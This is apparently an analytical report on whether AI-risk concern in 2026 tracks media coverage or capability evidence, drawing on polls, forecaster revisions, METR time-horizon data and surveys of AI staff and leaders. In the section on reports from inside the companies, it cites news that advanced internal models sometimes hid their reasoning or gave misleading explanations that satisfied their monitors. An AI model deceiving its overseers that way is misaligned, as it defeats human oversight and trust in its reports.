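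Campaigners may also choose when to seek publicity. The Stanford Review argues that people connected with effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on AI risk, used the break-in, the letter and the resignation in a planned campaign. It documents shared funders and past jobs, and two nonprofits helped organise the letter. This doesn't show that the signatories were insincere. ASCII.jp found no independent evidence that political groups or funders had organised Coxon's actions. Kleine Zeitung reports that Coxon revised the posts with a friend and asked about ten people to share them, but had hoped only for something "a bit viral".

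Timing would still be a weaker test of what drives concern if campaigners planned their publicity. Suppose leaders respond only to coverage, and campaigners always wait for an alarming incident before seeking coverage. Concern would then rise after every incident, as the evidence explanation predicts, even though the incidents did not directly change anyone's views.

### What the public polls add

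The public's view of AI's impact worsened only slightly in September 2026, when any large and rapid effect of media coverage should have been visible. Coxon's post had more than 70 million views by the next day's PBS News Hour and more than 150 million by 11 September. In a poll that ended on 20 September, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight, but the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society was 39%, up from 36% in August, according to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026).

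That was the highest figure since the question began in March, but the poll had only 1,277 respondents. If the August poll was about the same size, chance alone would produce a gap of three points or more about one time in eight. The August figure also came after OpenAI's disclosure, so it doesn't measure opinion before the summer's events. The question was also about AI's present impact, while Coxon's warning was about the future. The rise from 39% to 44% in Anthropic's public polling is better evidence of a real change, though in expectations rather than worry.

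Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports another poll, conducted between 13 and 15 September, in which 63% of 2,064 American adults saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity and 48% wanted to pause development. There was no matching poll from before the resignation, so these figures can't show whether concern rose. About half of the respondents thought AI leaders who gave such warnings meant them, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Such doubts may be one reason heavy coverage changes opinion less than the size of its audience would suggest.

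Pollsters surveyed the public in August and in September, but nobody appears to have asked experts or leaders the same question in both months.

### Weekly surveys and dated coverage

Weekly surveys of experts and leaders would make the order of events much clearer, but recruiting a new sample every week would be impractical. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55% in the share who put the probability of extinction at 10% or more, researchers would need about 1,600 people each week. That is roughly as many as AI Impacts analysed in its 2024 survey. A fixed panel would need far fewer people, and researchers could question a random quarter of it each week, so nobody would have to answer more than about once a month.

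Researchers would also need daily counts of news stories, with reports of new capabilities counted separately from reports of other people's fears. For each capability, they would record when company staff learned of it and when the public did. If evidence drives concern, staff with early access should change their answers before the public announcement. If coverage drives it, answers should also change after stories that report no new capability, and concern should fade as coverage declines. Concern based on evidence should last longer, because people still know what they learned about AI's dangers after the coverage ends.

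A small version of this test may already be possible. LEAP's ninth wave was open from 19 May to 10 June 2026, and Anthropic called for a pause mechanism on 4 June. The security practitioners' survey was open during both that announcement and the launch of GPT-5.6. If the organisers kept the date of each response, they could compare answers from before and after each event. This would take almost no work, though early and late respondents may differ, and 111 practitioners are too few to reveal a small change.

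## Whether the same people change their estimates as AI improves

People's concern should change when AI progress surprises them, rather than with every sign of progress. To judge whether people respond sensibly to a result, researchers need to know what each person predicted and how concerned that person was before and after it. Surveys of concern seldom collect all three.

### Surprise matters more than progress

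Suppose a person puts the risk of an AI disaster at 6% if AI passes a particular test and at 2% if it fails. Their estimate before the test depends on how likely they think a pass is. If they expect a pass with 70% probability, it should be

0.70 × 6% + 0.30 × 2% = 4.8%

If they give a pass only a 10% chance, it should be

0.10 × 6% + 0.90 × 2% = 2.4%

Then AI passes, and both versions of this person should move to 6%. The estimate rises by a quarter for the one who expected AI to pass and by a factor of two and a half for the one who didn't, although both saw the same result and agree about what it means.

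More generally, let p be the probability they gave to a pass, and r the risk after a failure divided by the risk after a pass (here, one third). A pass should multiply their estimate by

1 / (p + (1 − p) × r)

The multiplier is close to 1 if p is close to 1, because the person had already included the danger in their estimate, or if r is close to 1, because they think the test has little to do with the danger. Someone can therefore have good reason to keep the same level of concern while AI improves quickly. But this can be negligent if they were surprised by a result they had considered important. Researchers can't distinguish these cases with a survey that records only the final estimate.

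A person with consistent beliefs can't expect to become more worried, because the possible rises and falls in their estimate balance out on average. If a forecaster revises in the same direction year after year, they have either been unlucky or keep starting from a wrong estimate.

### The same panellists, nine months apart

The best evidence about individuals comes from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Panellists estimated in the summer of 2025, and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026, how much AI will have affected society by 2040. They used the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their impact. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Each panellist assigned a probability to each level, which gives an average level for each person.

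Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's mean barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. The superforecasters had expected less from AI and raised their estimates more, so the gap between their mean and the experts' shrank by about half. We would expect this if both groups saw the same progress and it surprised the superforecasters more.

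Most people (74%) stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than that. But one point on this scale is the difference between credit cards and electricity, so a person could stay within it and still have changed their mind considerably. The falls are harder to interpret, because these people, about 29 in all, lowered their forecasts during nine months of rapid progress. Some may have expected even more progress, and others may have found it hard to answer such an abstract question the same way twice.

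Much of the increase seems to have come from people giving up on low forecasts, with less change in how many expected a wholly new era. The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice moved from level 7 to level 8. Yet the experts' probability for level 9 or above hardly changed. In 2025 it was 32%, as Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, and in 2026 it was 35%. (These two figures cover everyone who answered each survey, so a few points could come from changes in who took part.)

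The scale measures the size of AI's impact, whether good or bad, so a higher rating doesn't necessarily mean more concern. A level 10 technology could end most disease or end humanity. In the same 2026 survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive overall. But in LEAP's ninth wave, experts associated faster progress with a higher risk of catastrophe, so a panellist who moved up the scale may well have become more worried too. Asking the ninth wave's catastrophe questions again would test this directly.

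### Three hours by the end of the year

LEAP's eighth wave also asked for a forecast that METR could check within months. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the measure. METR pays skilled people to complete software tasks and times them. It then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needed. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the model has a predicted 80% chance of success. It measures the difficulty of the task rather than how long an AI can work by itself.

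When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which was already above the public's forecast.

The forecast rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months implies a doubling about every seven months. That is close to the average from 2019 to 2025, when the horizon doubled a little less than twice a year, according to Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a more recent doubling time of four months, which would have turned 1.5 hours into more than six by the end of December. The median expert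 apparently expected AI to return to its older, slower pace.

In November, METR revised the benchmark in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. The record is therefore very unlikely to end the year anywhere near 3.4 hours.

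The same update included some reassuring results. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, but its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports. Someone who thinks the danger depends on AI having good judgement could reasonably be surprised by the time horizon without changing their level of concern.

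Equal jumps in the time horizon can also reflect different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who treated them as equal would have overestimated the progress in the first and underestimated it in the second.

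### What forecasters expected in 2022

Forecasters had made the same kind of mistake before. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on dangers including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. When the institute reviewed their accuracy, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known.

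Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that later happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
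| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results were closely related, because a general improvement in language models could produce all of them. The forecasters may therefore have made one large mistake rather than four separate ones. If the results had been unrelated, the experts' figures would imply about a 1-in-500 chance of all four happening, and the superforecasters' about 1 in 32,000.

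Superforecasters and experts both expected far more from green technology than it delivered, so they weren't biased towards slow progress in every subject. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical individual in either group did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

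Participants' accuracy on these short-run questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of risk by 2100, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. The institute had hoped that accuracy would show whose estimates of extinction to trust, but it did not.

This is weak evidence. The accuracy scores combined AI with hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, so a relationship that exists only for AI might not show up in them. Benchmark forecasts also test only beliefs about capability, P(c), not the deeper disagreements over P(D | c). Participants gave their risk estimates in 2022, before they knew how wrong they would be about AI, so the comparison can't show whether the surprise changed anyone's mind.

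The later LEAP results suggest that superforecasters as a group learned to expect faster AI progress. They gave the lowest odds to AI progress in the tournament, but they made the largest revision between LEAP's first and eighth waves, and by the eighth they expected slightly faster progress than the experts. Their median forecast for an 80% time horizon of eight hours was 2028, while the experts' was 2030. However, the tournament and LEAP had different panels, so some of this change may reflect who took part.

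### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer and LEAP panellist, compared several groups' forecasts of AI progress with what had happened. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Developments that those leaders expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

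Todd predicted faster progress than most forecasters did, but his forecasts were still too low. In August 2025, he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. According to Murphy and colleagues, the median LEAP expert expected a FrontierMath score of 75% by 2030, and only 23% of the experts thought the score would reach 90% by then.

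Famous mathematical problems produced the largest errors. The median researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey didn't expect AI to solve one before about 2054. LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Spread evenly over the period, that is about 4% a year, which implied roughly a 1-in-20 chance of a solution as early as September 2026. Todd had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

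Todd identifies two causes. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the faster trend and the older one. Todd had also misjudged how scores grow. When progress is exponential, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can become a high one surprisingly fast. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and made more accurate forecasts afterwards. For example, Todd predicted an 80% time horizon of six hours for the end of 2026, which seemed on track in October.

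Forecasts about the economy were much more accurate. Most forecasters had expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. AI helped with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, not far above the 4% that most people had predicted. Someone who saw AI solve open problems in mathematics but didn't become more worried about mass unemployment in 2026 wasn't ignoring the evidence.

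Todd chose which forecasts to score, and the conclusion supports what Todd had already argued publicly in March 2025, that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. There is some evidence on the other side. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey that asked people to forecast AI benchmark scores for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the median forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The only large error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median forecast was 20 points too low.

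At least one group of forecasters predicted the FrontierMath score almost exactly, and expected a higher score for the end of 2025 than Todd did for the end of 2026. So not everyone underestimated progress, and forecasts a year ahead may be easier than longer ones. But the clear misses in this survey were underestimates, like all the others.

### Forecasters who changed their minds twice

The forecasters who have revised most publicly work at the AI Futures Project, a research group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, and a colleague, Eli Lifland, both moved their dates later during 2025. So did Peter Wildeford and Dario Amodei. In 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs forward again, and so did Cotra, who had recently joined METR:

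| Forecaster | What they forecast | Earlier answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 24 hours (January) | Over 100 hours (March) |
| Kokotajlo | AI that a company would keep even if it meant losing all its software engineers | Late 2029 (around January) | Mid 2028 (April) |
| Kokotajlo | AI that a company would prefer to all its human researchers | 50% chance before 2029 (August) | 2027 (November) |
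| Lifland | The same | About 2030 | 2027 (November) |

Revising estimates in both directions is a good sign, whereas people who only ever move their dates earlier have probably been starting with dates that are too late. Cotra is a more worrying case in this respect, since the word "again" in the title of Cotra's article suggests an earlier revision in the same direction, but Cotra reacted quickly. In January, Cotra gave only about a one-in-five chance to a horizon above 40 hours by the end of the year. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, more than double the previous record of about five. Cotra abandoned the January forecast within weeks, while noting that the model's true figure could have been anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours.

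Cotra's new forecast may never be properly tested. In May, METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. As models exceed what the tests can measure, forecasters have to rely more on general impressions, which their expectations can shape more easily.

Kokotajlo's April revision combined measurement with impression. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, list new time-horizon data and a faster estimate of the doubling time, which for Kokotajlo fell from 5.5 months to four. But Kokotajlo also decided, because Opus 4.6 was so impressive, that AI could replace software engineers once its 80% horizon reached one year of human work instead of three. Cutting the requirement to a third removes about 1.6 doublings. At four months each, that is roughly six months, or about a third of the whole change. (The group's real model is more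 complicated and lets progress accelerate.)

### One report and a sudden rise in alarm

The November revisions followed a METR report on Anthropic, where four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks. On 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as in earlier years (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), mostly because AI was helping with the research. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down.

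Here, earlier dates clearly went together with fear. Kokotajlo wrote that he was "scared, sad, and angry", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Lifland was very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within three to 12 months.

Kokotajlo had given such an acceleration only about a 4% chance, as Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, so a large revision was to be expected. By the earlier formula, a result that someone thought 4% likely can multiply their estimate of the danger by up to 25. But a report that progress has accelerated isn't quite the same thing as an acceleration. Suppose METR would have reported one with 80% probability if it was real, and with 10% probability if it wasn't. Someone who started at 4% should then end up at

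(0.04 × 0.80) / (0.04 × 0.80 + 0.96 × 0.10) = 25%

If the chance of a false report was only 1%, they should end up at 77%. The right reaction therefore depends heavily on how much people trust the report, and outsiders had little basis for judging it because Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence. Mother Jones notes that OpenAI soon afterwards published much richer data on a similar measure and found only a small increase in its own rate of progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland also had other evidence, so these invented numbers don't show that they changed their estimates too much.

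Mowshowitz thinks that many people who made big revisions to their estimates in November should have revised them earlier. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving itself), Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up about six weeks before METR's report. Yet METR's own team had not expected much acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz also worries that some people have now revised too far, and puts the chance of AI that can replace human researchers by the end of 2027 below 50%.

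*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, makes a stronger case for over-reaction. Benchmarks use tidy tasks that a computer can mark, whereas real work is messier. Naam compares the forecasts with internal data from OpenAI and Google, and finds that AI succeeds there only on much shorter tasks than the charts imply. From June to October, the length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success also grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extended METR trend would predict. If Naam is right, people who raised their concern in line with the benchmark reacted to real progress but overestimated its size. Naam's argument leaves out Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable data and is the company that METR found to be accelerating.

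The people who became alarmed in November are a small group who read and influence one another, and Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same forecasting model, so their revisions are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones. Even in this community, according to Mother Jones, most people still expect the extreme dangers in a few years rather than a few months.

### Too slow or too fast?

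Most forecasters have been too slow to revise their estimates of what AI can do. In LEAP's eighth wave, the median panellist still predicted the older, slower pace on the next measure, even though AI had already beaten most panellists' end-of-2026 forecasts on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro. Bad luck could explain a few unexpectedly good results, but it is a less plausible explanation for failing to adjust after them. Superforecasters revised their estimates more, which suggests that they were catching up, although their earlier forecasts had been further off.

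In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 debate, the median participant on each side said in advance that ordinary signs of progress would not change their estimate of the risk from AI. If they meant it, they were right to leave their estimates alone when those signs appeared, and doing so doesn't show that their concern was too low. The median in AI Impacts' surveys has also stayed steady, but each wave questioned different researchers, so it can't show whether individuals changed their estimates. In the virus laboratory trial, one of the few direct tests, forecasters slightly lowered their median estimate of an outbreak after AI did worse than they had expected. No comparable study has followed the same people's estimates of the probability of catastrophe through 2026, when most of the surprises came from AI doing better than expected.

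Over-reaction is possible but not yet established, and it would involve at most a few dozen prominent people. Their forecasts can be checked because they give a date. If leading companies still depend on human researchers at the end of 2027, and nobody has deliberately slowed development, that will be evidence against the November revisions and in favour of those who waited for better data.

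## Whether the people closest to the technology worry most

If evidence of what AI can do drives concern, people who see that evidence first-hand should report different levels of concern from people who rely on the news. Staff at the leading AI companies have the best access, because they work with models that almost nobody outside has used. The gap between their concern and that of outsiders should open when staff first see a new model and narrow once everyone else can use it. Staff could be more worried than outsiders or less, since internal tests can alarm people or reassure them.

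A gap in concern between AI company staff and other people would not by itself prove that access to the technology caused it. Staff also differ because they chose to work on AI, and many own shares in their employer.

### Reports from inside the companies

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Mills cited more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who said recent gains in reasoning had shocked researchers and made the models difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Mills also reported that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations that satisfied the people monitoring them.

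Some of these sources thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted companies to stop training new models entirely. Staff had also discussed keeping the strongest models for internal use. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal wouldn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. It had already delayed the early training of one recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

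The evidence explanation predicts this kind of concern, because the sources were worried about particular behaviour that outsiders couldn't see. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* also cites the AI commentator Andrew Curran, who said attitudes changed in June among his acquaintances at AI companies because of what they saw in internal tests. If Curran is right, their concern rose before OpenAI disclosed the July break-in and about three months before Jacob Coxon's resignation. But this is one person's impression of an unknown number of acquaintances.

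Mills's article is not a survey either. Its two dozen sources are a tiny fraction of the companies' staff, and some worked elsewhere. People who talk to reporters are also probably more worried than colleagues who don't. "Many employees" could mean a tenth or most of them. Someone can also think a model is unsafe to release without expecting a catastrophe. For example, a model that helps criminals break into computers could be too dangerous to release even if it doesn't threaten anyone's survival.

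Staff at AI companies were also worried long before these models existed, when AI was far weaker. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, March 2024) described a US government-commissioned report whose co-author called the level of concern "difficult to overstate". Each generation of models may have alarmed staff again, or many of them might have been worried whatever the models could do.

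### Do senior staff worry more?

After Coxon resigned, Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes this remark and Evan Hubinger's personal estimate of a greater than 10% chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade. Nolan calls that close to the 10% AI researchers gave in 2022 when AI Impacts asked them about losing control of AI. However, the AI Impacts question had no deadline and also covered permanent disempowerment, so Hubinger's estimate is considerably more alarming.

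Senior staff presumably see more internal results, so Marks's observation fits the idea that access raises concern. But senior people have often been at a company longer, and Anthropic has always presented itself as unusually concerned about safety, so its early employees may already have been worried when they arrived.

Marks's remark also conflicts with Mills's report that several employees of leading AI companies think executives have lost touch with how severe the risks are. Marks may have meant senior researchers rather than executives. Or executives may worry more than their employees realise, since Coxon claims that many executives are more fearful in private than in public.

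Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, thought OpenAI's staff hadn't really absorbed what was at stake, whereas Anthropic's staff understood the risks but felt trapped in a race. Both companies have unreleased models that are far ahead of their public ones. If Coxon's description is accurate, something other than access to these models must explain the difference, such as the kind of people each company attracts or how colleagues talk to one another. Anthropic's staff were also much more likely than OpenAI's to sign the July letter about controlling the pace of AI.

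### Why safety leaders can't settle the question

People who work full time on AI safety give some of the highest estimates of the danger. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%.

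The median is well above the 5% or 10% that AI researchers have typically given in AI Impacts' surveys. But the summit's question didn't mention AI, so the answers also include nuclear war and other causes. Respondents interpreted disempowerment differently, too. One didn't count a future in which human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they are today no longer existed.

The larger problem is that people who are worried about AI are more likely to choose safety work. Suppose that 1,000 people train in AI, of whom 100 put the risk of catastrophe at 25% and 900 put it at 2%. If 40% of the worried people and 1% of the others go into AI safety, the field will have 40 worried members and nine unworried ones. The averages are then

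Everyone: (100 × 25% + 900 × 2%) / 1,000 = 4.3%

Safety workers: (40 × 25% + 9 × 2%) / 49 = 20.8%

The safety workers' average is almost five times as high, and their median is 25%, even though nobody in the example has learned anything or changed their mind. A real survey of safety workers could therefore produce a high figure even if access to evidence had affected no one.

Invitations can add a second selection effect. One critic of the summit survey argued that the organisers had chosen guests partly for their views, and had recommended memos promoting those views before people answered. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, and had already been thinking about the questions for a long time.

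Safety leaders may still be right. Those who took up the work because they were worried may have had good reasons, and they have since spent years studying the problem. To find out whether studying it made them more worried, researchers would need their estimates from before they started.

### Four surveys of leaders

Most leaders have never used an unreleased model, so they should be less affected by the latest internal results. Four recent surveys cover people who make decisions or advise on them. The polling firm Povaddo (2026) surveyed policy professionals. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. Just Capital's *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026) covers executives and investors, and the World Economic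 Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) covers decision-makers and experts from many fields.

| Survey | Who answered | Dates | What they were asked | Question about reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Povaddo | 151 policy professionals in the US and 150 in the EU | 6–18 January 2026 | Whether AI poses an existential threat to humanity, among 35 or more questions | None reported |
| Brandt and Segal | 362 people, mostly CFR members | 30 April–16 June 2026 | How widely advanced AI will spread and how coherent its governance will be by 2035 | Optional, on which futures would be most stable |
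| Just Capital | 105 executives and board members, about 100 investors | 16–24 April 2026 | How concerned they are about AI issues, from 1 to 10 | None reported |
| World Economic Forum | 1,302 people in business, government, academia and civil society | 12 August–22 September 2025 | How severe 33 global risks will be, from 1 to 7 | Optional, on the likeliest crisis of 2026 |

None of the four surveys asked respondents to explain their level of worry about AI in particular, and all finished before OpenAI disclosed the July break-in.

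### An existential threat, or a failure to govern

In Povaddo's survey, 41% of the US policy professionals and 29% of those in the EU said AI poses an existential threat to humanity. With about 150 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 35. Povaddo sells the full results for $500, and its public summary doesn't give the exact question or define "existential threat". People who put the probability of extinction anywhere from 1% to 50% could reasonably agree that AI poses such a threat.

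Povaddo suggests that Europeans may be less concerned because the EU passed the AI Act, a broad law regulating AI. People who trust the law might expect fewer disasters from AI of the same capability, which would lower P(D | c) in the earlier formula. However, the transatlantic gap was even wider on employment, where 57% of US respondents and 34% of Europeans thought AI was already hurting their country's labour market. The AI Act doesn't stop companies from replacing workers, so it can't easily explain that gap. Differences in the labour markets, or in how each country discusses AI, seem at least as likely to explain it.

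The CFR survey asked respondents for forecasts, not how worried they were. Only 5% expected domestic institutions, such as courts and regulators, to keep up with AI by 2035, and more than 80% expected international governance to be more fragmented than coherent. These gloomy forecasts don't measure how much respondents fear a disaster, because someone can expect weak rules and still think AI will be fairly harmless.

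Experts who answered the Council on Foreign Relations' questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, rated how much each of seven events would affect governance if it happened. More than 70% thought a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent, and more than 70% thought the same of a binding treaty. They were not asked which event was more likely to happen, so the Council's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* goes beyond their answers when it says that more than 70% see an accident as the most likely trigger for change.

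The CFR results also show how much an overall figure can depend on who answers. Overall, 46% expected a few actors to control the most advanced AI in 2035, and 54% expected it to spread to dozens. Among respondents aged 65 or older, who made up 41% of those giving their age, only 32% expected concentration, compared with 57% of the two groups aged 35 to 64 combined. With a younger membership and the same views within each age group, a majority would therefore have expected concentration.

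### Thirtieth now, fifth later

The World Economic Forum's respondents ranked "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" 30th of 33 risks over the next two years, but fifth over the next ten. The Forum says this was the largest rise of any risk. Both rankings came from the same survey, so differences in access or in exposure to the news can't easily explain the change. The respondents apparently expected AI to become much more dangerous, which supports the view that leaders' concern depends heavily on expectations.

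A rank can also rise because other risks fall. Conflict over trade and economic power, for example, ranked first over two years but 19th over ten. But AI's severity score also rose more than most. The Forum suggests that AI's short-term rank may also be low because people counted its present harms under other headings, such as misinformation (ranked second). That may be part of the reason, although misinformation still ranked fourth over ten years, when AI also ranked high.

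AI also ranked eighth for 2026 alone, but on a different question, which asked respondents to choose the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis that year. Only 4%, or about 52 people, chose AI. A small group of very worried people can put a risk in the top ten on that question, but they can barely change the average scores used for the two-year ranking. Depending on which ranking it used, the Forum could truthfully report that leaders consider AI one of the most pressing risks or one of the least pressing.

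### Executives and investors

Just Capital's quarterly surveys allow a fairer comparison between groups, because they put many of the same questions to executives, investors and the public. In the first wave, in late 2025, 62% of investors, 53% of the public and 46% of corporate leaders called AI safety and security a priority concern, as Just Capital (2025) reports. So the people who decide how companies use AI were less concerned than the people who invest in those companies. (The public sample includes only people who use AI or are interested in it, so it isn't a typical cross-section of Americans.)

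Investors' answers have also changed more. The share who rated their concern about safety and security at 8 or above fell from 62% to 50% in January 2026, then returned to 62% in April. Just Capital links the rise to three events between January and April: Anthropic's disclosure about its Mythos model, failures of a popular AI agent called OpenClaw, and a widely read memo that speculated about the economic dangers of AI. The first two are capability evidence, but the memo is closer to media attention. Just Capital didn't ask investors why they were worried, so its explanation is a guess.

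The changes may mostly reflect chance and differences between the samples. Investors in the first wave were connected with a charity, the Robin Hood Foundation, while a research company recruited those in the second. Just Capital (2026) warns that the two samples aren't equivalent. The April rise is more believable because the same company recruited both groups being compared. But if each group had about 100 people, chance would produce a 12-point change roughly one time in 12. Investors' concern about social stability rose by 17 points over the same period, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

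Corporate leaders remained optimistic. In April, 90% expected AI to be good for society overall within five years, compared with 93% in the first wave, and 98% expected it to be good for their own company. All three groups considered misinformation and malicious use the greatest safety threats. Loss of control ranked lower, though concern about it had grown since January.

### Comparing groups that answered different questions

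These surveys don't show which group is most worried, because each asked a different question. In Povaddo's survey, 41% of US policy professionals saw an existential threat. They look far more worried than the AI researchers in the University College London survey, 3.4% of whom named existential risk as their main worry, but less worried than AI Impacts' respondents, about half of whom gave extinction or a similar disaster at least a 10% chance.

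The national security practitioners surveyed in 2026 are also hard to place in this comparison. They ranged from former under secretaries to retired senior officers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), and their estimates were for a different disaster happening by a set date.

Even the division between people who see AI for themselves and people who only hear about it is not always clear. In the CFR survey, 55% of those who described their habits used AI language models every day at work, and about 23 respondents worked for AI laboratories or infrastructure companies. The questionnaire recorded these details and people's familiarity with AI, so CFR could compare the forecasts of heavy users and industry staff with those of other respondents. That would be a modest but useful test of whether access to AI makes a difference, because everyone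 answered the same questions.

Anthropic's August polls did put the same questions to AI company staff and the public, but asked about capabilities and jobs rather than catastrophe.

### Access, selection, money, role and country

Selection is the best-supported explanation for the very high estimates among safety leaders, since it would produce them even if access had no effect. It could also affect whole companies, for instance if worried people are more likely to join Anthropic. But it can't easily explain a sudden change among existing employees. If attitudes inside the companies did change in mid-2026, new evidence is a more plausible cause, though colleagues may also have influenced one another.

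Financial interest is a poor explanation for employees' warnings. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any shares would have vested. Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, but had criticised that company as well. Resigning before the Anthropic shares vested is good evidence that Coxon was sincere, although Coxon could still be mistaken.

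Employees who stay have more to lose if warnings alarm investors. IBTimes UK notes that Anthropic's shares fell below their initial offering price for the first time on the morning Mills's article appeared. One morning's trading doesn't show what caused the fall, but it gives no support to the idea that frightening stories help sell shares. Financial interest therefore seems more likely to lead staff to understate their fears, or to persuade themselves that the danger is manageable, than to exaggerate. The exception is the formal list of risks for investors that US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. Because the list is required, a warning there is weak evidence that anyone at the company is worried.

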